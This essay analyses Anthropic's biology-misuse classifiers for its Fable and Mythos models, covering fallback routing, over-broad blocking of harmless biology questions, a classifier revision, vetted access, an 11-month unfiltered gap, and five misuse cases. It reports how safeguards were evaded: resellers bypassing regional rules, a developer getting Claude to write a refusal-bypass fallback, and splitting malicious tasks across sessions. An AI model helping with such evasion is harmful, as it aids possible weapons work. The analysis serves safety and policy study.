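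The wider filter is a precaution against an ability that Anthropic doesn't think its models have yet. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Biology experts gave the model's helpfulness a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had raised the threshold for this ability from a model that can "significantly help" such a project to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The company acknowledged that its models may already provide significant help, so they might have crossed the old threshold.

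At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all three subjects, so it is only an upper limit for biology. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the probe system flagged in the December 2025 shadow deployment, because one session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries and the filters flagged 0.25% of queries at random, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. In practice, fallbacks were probably concentrated among a few kinds of users, such as biologists, who could expect them in most sessions.

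In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. The medical exam refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded fit that description.

In many of these interruptions, the classifier applied its rules correctly. A question about how cells divide is harmless, but if the rules cover nearly all of biology, a classifier that flags it is doing what its developers intended. Better training can reduce how often a classifier misapplies its rules, but helping harmless users whose questions fall under those rules requires different rules or some knowledge of who is asking.

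### Whether the filters include a probe

The biology filters probably include a streaming probe, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. The company designed its probe cascade for weapons content and tested it on live traffic six months before the Fable 5 launch. It also says Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has the same two-stage design. But Anthropic called the classifiers "separate AI systems" at the June launch, "smaller, automated AI systems" in August, and "real-time classifier guards" in the September system card. The first two phrases fit an external classifier better than a probe, although they could loosely describe a cascade whose second stage is a separate model.

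Even if Anthropic confirmed that there is a probe, outsiders couldn't work out what share of the fallbacks it caused, because the fallback rate also depends on the written rules, the training data, the alarm thresholds and the mix of users. Fable 5's history is therefore good evidence of what running a biology filter on a public service is like, but weak evidence of how well probes work.

### Answering with a weaker model

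When a filter sends a harmless user to a fallback model instead of refusing, the user still gets an answer and loses only the difference in quality between the two models. That difference can change quickly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks. Claude Opus 5, which by then had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, scored 29.0%, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is within the margin of error, so on this kind of work a user diverted from Fable 5 lost nothing measurable. A user diverted from Fable 5.1 got a model with a success rate about 45% lower.

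An attacker also gets an answer from the weaker model, so the fallback is safe only if that model is much less useful for weapons work or has adequate filters of its own. The difference in capability may not last. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports November results on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, close to the 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and above the 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organizations in September. If Fable 5.2 hands biology requests to Opus 5.5, Opus's filters now provide almost all the protection for this task.

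The system notifies users of each fallback, so attackers learn when they have triggered the filter, as they would from a refusal. A silent switch would give attackers less feedback, but scientists could then rely on a weaker model's answer without knowing it.

Fallbacks can still drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's account, and it also covers the cybersecurity filters.

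### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic announced that, in its own testing, a new version of the classifier had cut biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change would mainly benefit doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

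Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, and consulted internal and external experts. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic wanted to block.

In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction applied to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it said the reduction was in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks in the test came from such requests. If these requests had caused 60% of fallbacks and professional work the rest, an 85% cut in those fallbacks alone would have reduced the total by 51%. The September description is safer to rely on because Anthropic deliberately left most professional work restricted.

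Neither figure shows whether detection got worse. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm, but it gave no detection rate.

Anthropic illustrates the update with a diagram in which requests run from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The June boundary lies far toward the harmless end, so the classifier also blocks a wide safety margin of questions that are very likely innocent. The August boundary lies closer to the harmful end. Such a move normally lets more harmful requests through, but the company also says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could offset the loss. Outsiders would need both versions' results on the same harmful requests to know whether it did.

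Anthropic's bounties on its biology classifiers ran from April 20 to September 11, so they covered both the launch and the revision. But the only result the company has published from them compares human attackers with its automated system, so it doesn't show whether later classifiers were harder to beat than earlier ones.

### Access for verified scientists

In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters removed. By September this plan had become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program offers Mythos 5.1 with filters adjusted for professional research, so participants still have a biology filter, but a more permissive one. The first participants had enrolled by then, but only US organizations could use the model.

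Everyone else in the field still had to use weaker models. When Anthropic announced discounts for academic laboratories in August, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models for the time being. Fable 5.1 kept the revised Fable 5's biology filters. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the verification program.

Anthropic's published scores give slight evidence of how much the filters affect scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the filters intervened, but 0.7 points is well below the standard error of about 4 points that it gave for this benchmark in September. The benchmark also covers science in general, so the gap could be much larger in a virology laboratory.

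OpenAI similarly runs a special access program for life science research, and it considers each applicant's safety and security controls and intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the system still blocks help with weapons. An OpenAI customer agreement limits participants to the uses in their approved application, such as vaccine development or public health work, and requires their institution to have authorized the research.

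Verification makes a dangerous purpose less likely before anyone considers the text, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence before blocking, even though an ambiguous question remains just as ambiguous. But safety then depends more on the vetting, because someone who gets through on false pretences or steals an approved user's account faces a weaker filter on a more capable model.

### Exchanges that no filter checked

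From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, The Next Web reported, citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no record showed that anything was wrong.

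Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

If Sonnet 5 missed little, this is fairly reassuring about what happened. But the gap lasted 11 months, which is less reassuring about how Anthropic checks its safeguards. The company concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. Sending a few known harmful prompts through every route to the model each day would probably have exposed the gap within a day, but improving a probe's detection rate by a few points would not have helped.

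### Five research projects

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its models for biology that could support weapons development. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), all five involved attempts to get around the company's regional restrictions, and none used a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

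| Research | What the biology classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Grant application for altering the chikungunya virus, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Study of how avian influenza adapts to mammals | Kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Did not block it |
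| Collection of venom molecules, with software to optimize them | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |
| Redesign of toxins by computer for a national research program | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended, and its alarm prompted a wider investigation. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built its own fallback, which used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the fallback's later code, after the developer presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its written results, which described the changes to the virus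 as a loss of function.

The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. If that estimate is right, the filters considerably reduced the help the researcher got from Claude, although they did not stop the project.

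The orthopoxvirus case raises a problem for Fable 5's fallback. A customer of an unauthorized reseller used Opus 5 to draft the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Fable 5's filter diverted virology questions to Opus 5, so a user who asked Fable 5 for the same help might still have got a complete draft, from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

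The light filtering in the two toxin cases was intentional. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, but these researchers were designing new molecules, largely with medical aims. The company banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. One researcher had told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports, which is suspicious but could also be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

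Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so the cases can't show how common such projects are. It also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation". The published evidence supports Klein's description better, because it shows state support and concealment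 but no case in which anyone established that the purpose was a weapon.

### Evidence spread over many exchanges

Streaming probes and exchange classifiers evaluate one exchange or conversation at a time. That suits the threat they were designed for, a novice who needs dangerous instructions, because the instructions look harmful. But a working scientist may need help with statistics, literature searches and grant writing, and each of those requests can be harmless by itself.

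A monitor that follows a whole project could in principle do better than one that starts afresh with each exchange, because it can combine weak evidence. If a certain kind of exchange is 5% more common in weapons projects than in vaccine projects, seeing one multiplies the odds of a weapons project by only 1.05. Seeing 200 would multiply the odds by about 17,000 if the exchanges were independent. That would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 1.7%, which is enough to justify an investigation but far too little to justify a ban. Exchanges within one project are not independent, so the real gain would be much smaller.

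Anthropic's computer-security cases show the same weakness. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one group building spying software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small tasks across several sessions.

To follow a project, a company has to know which exchanges belong together. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a score combined across the account would have mixed their work. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no record of its content. In June, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that span many requests. In September it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, automated checks run on data that the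 customer stores, and by default the customer does any human review. This would work well if one employee of a customer such as a bank were dishonest, but less well if the customer itself were running the project.

According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic also aims to have automated investigations across many users and interactions by January 2027. The investigations will start with cyberattacks, where an investigator can often find a victim or malicious software. Investigators may not find such clear evidence in biology. If a vaccine program and a weapons program would ask the same questions, investigators won't be able to tell them apart, even from thousands of exchanges.

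Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biology help should go only to verified users, backed by information about their institutions and records of what they do. This conclusion also supports the company's own access program, but the toxin cases are a good argument for restricting access this way, because no threshold would have allowed the medical research and blocked the same work for a weapon. Vetting would also have to cover the programs that scientists work for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Many of them could have described their work honestly and passed a credential check.
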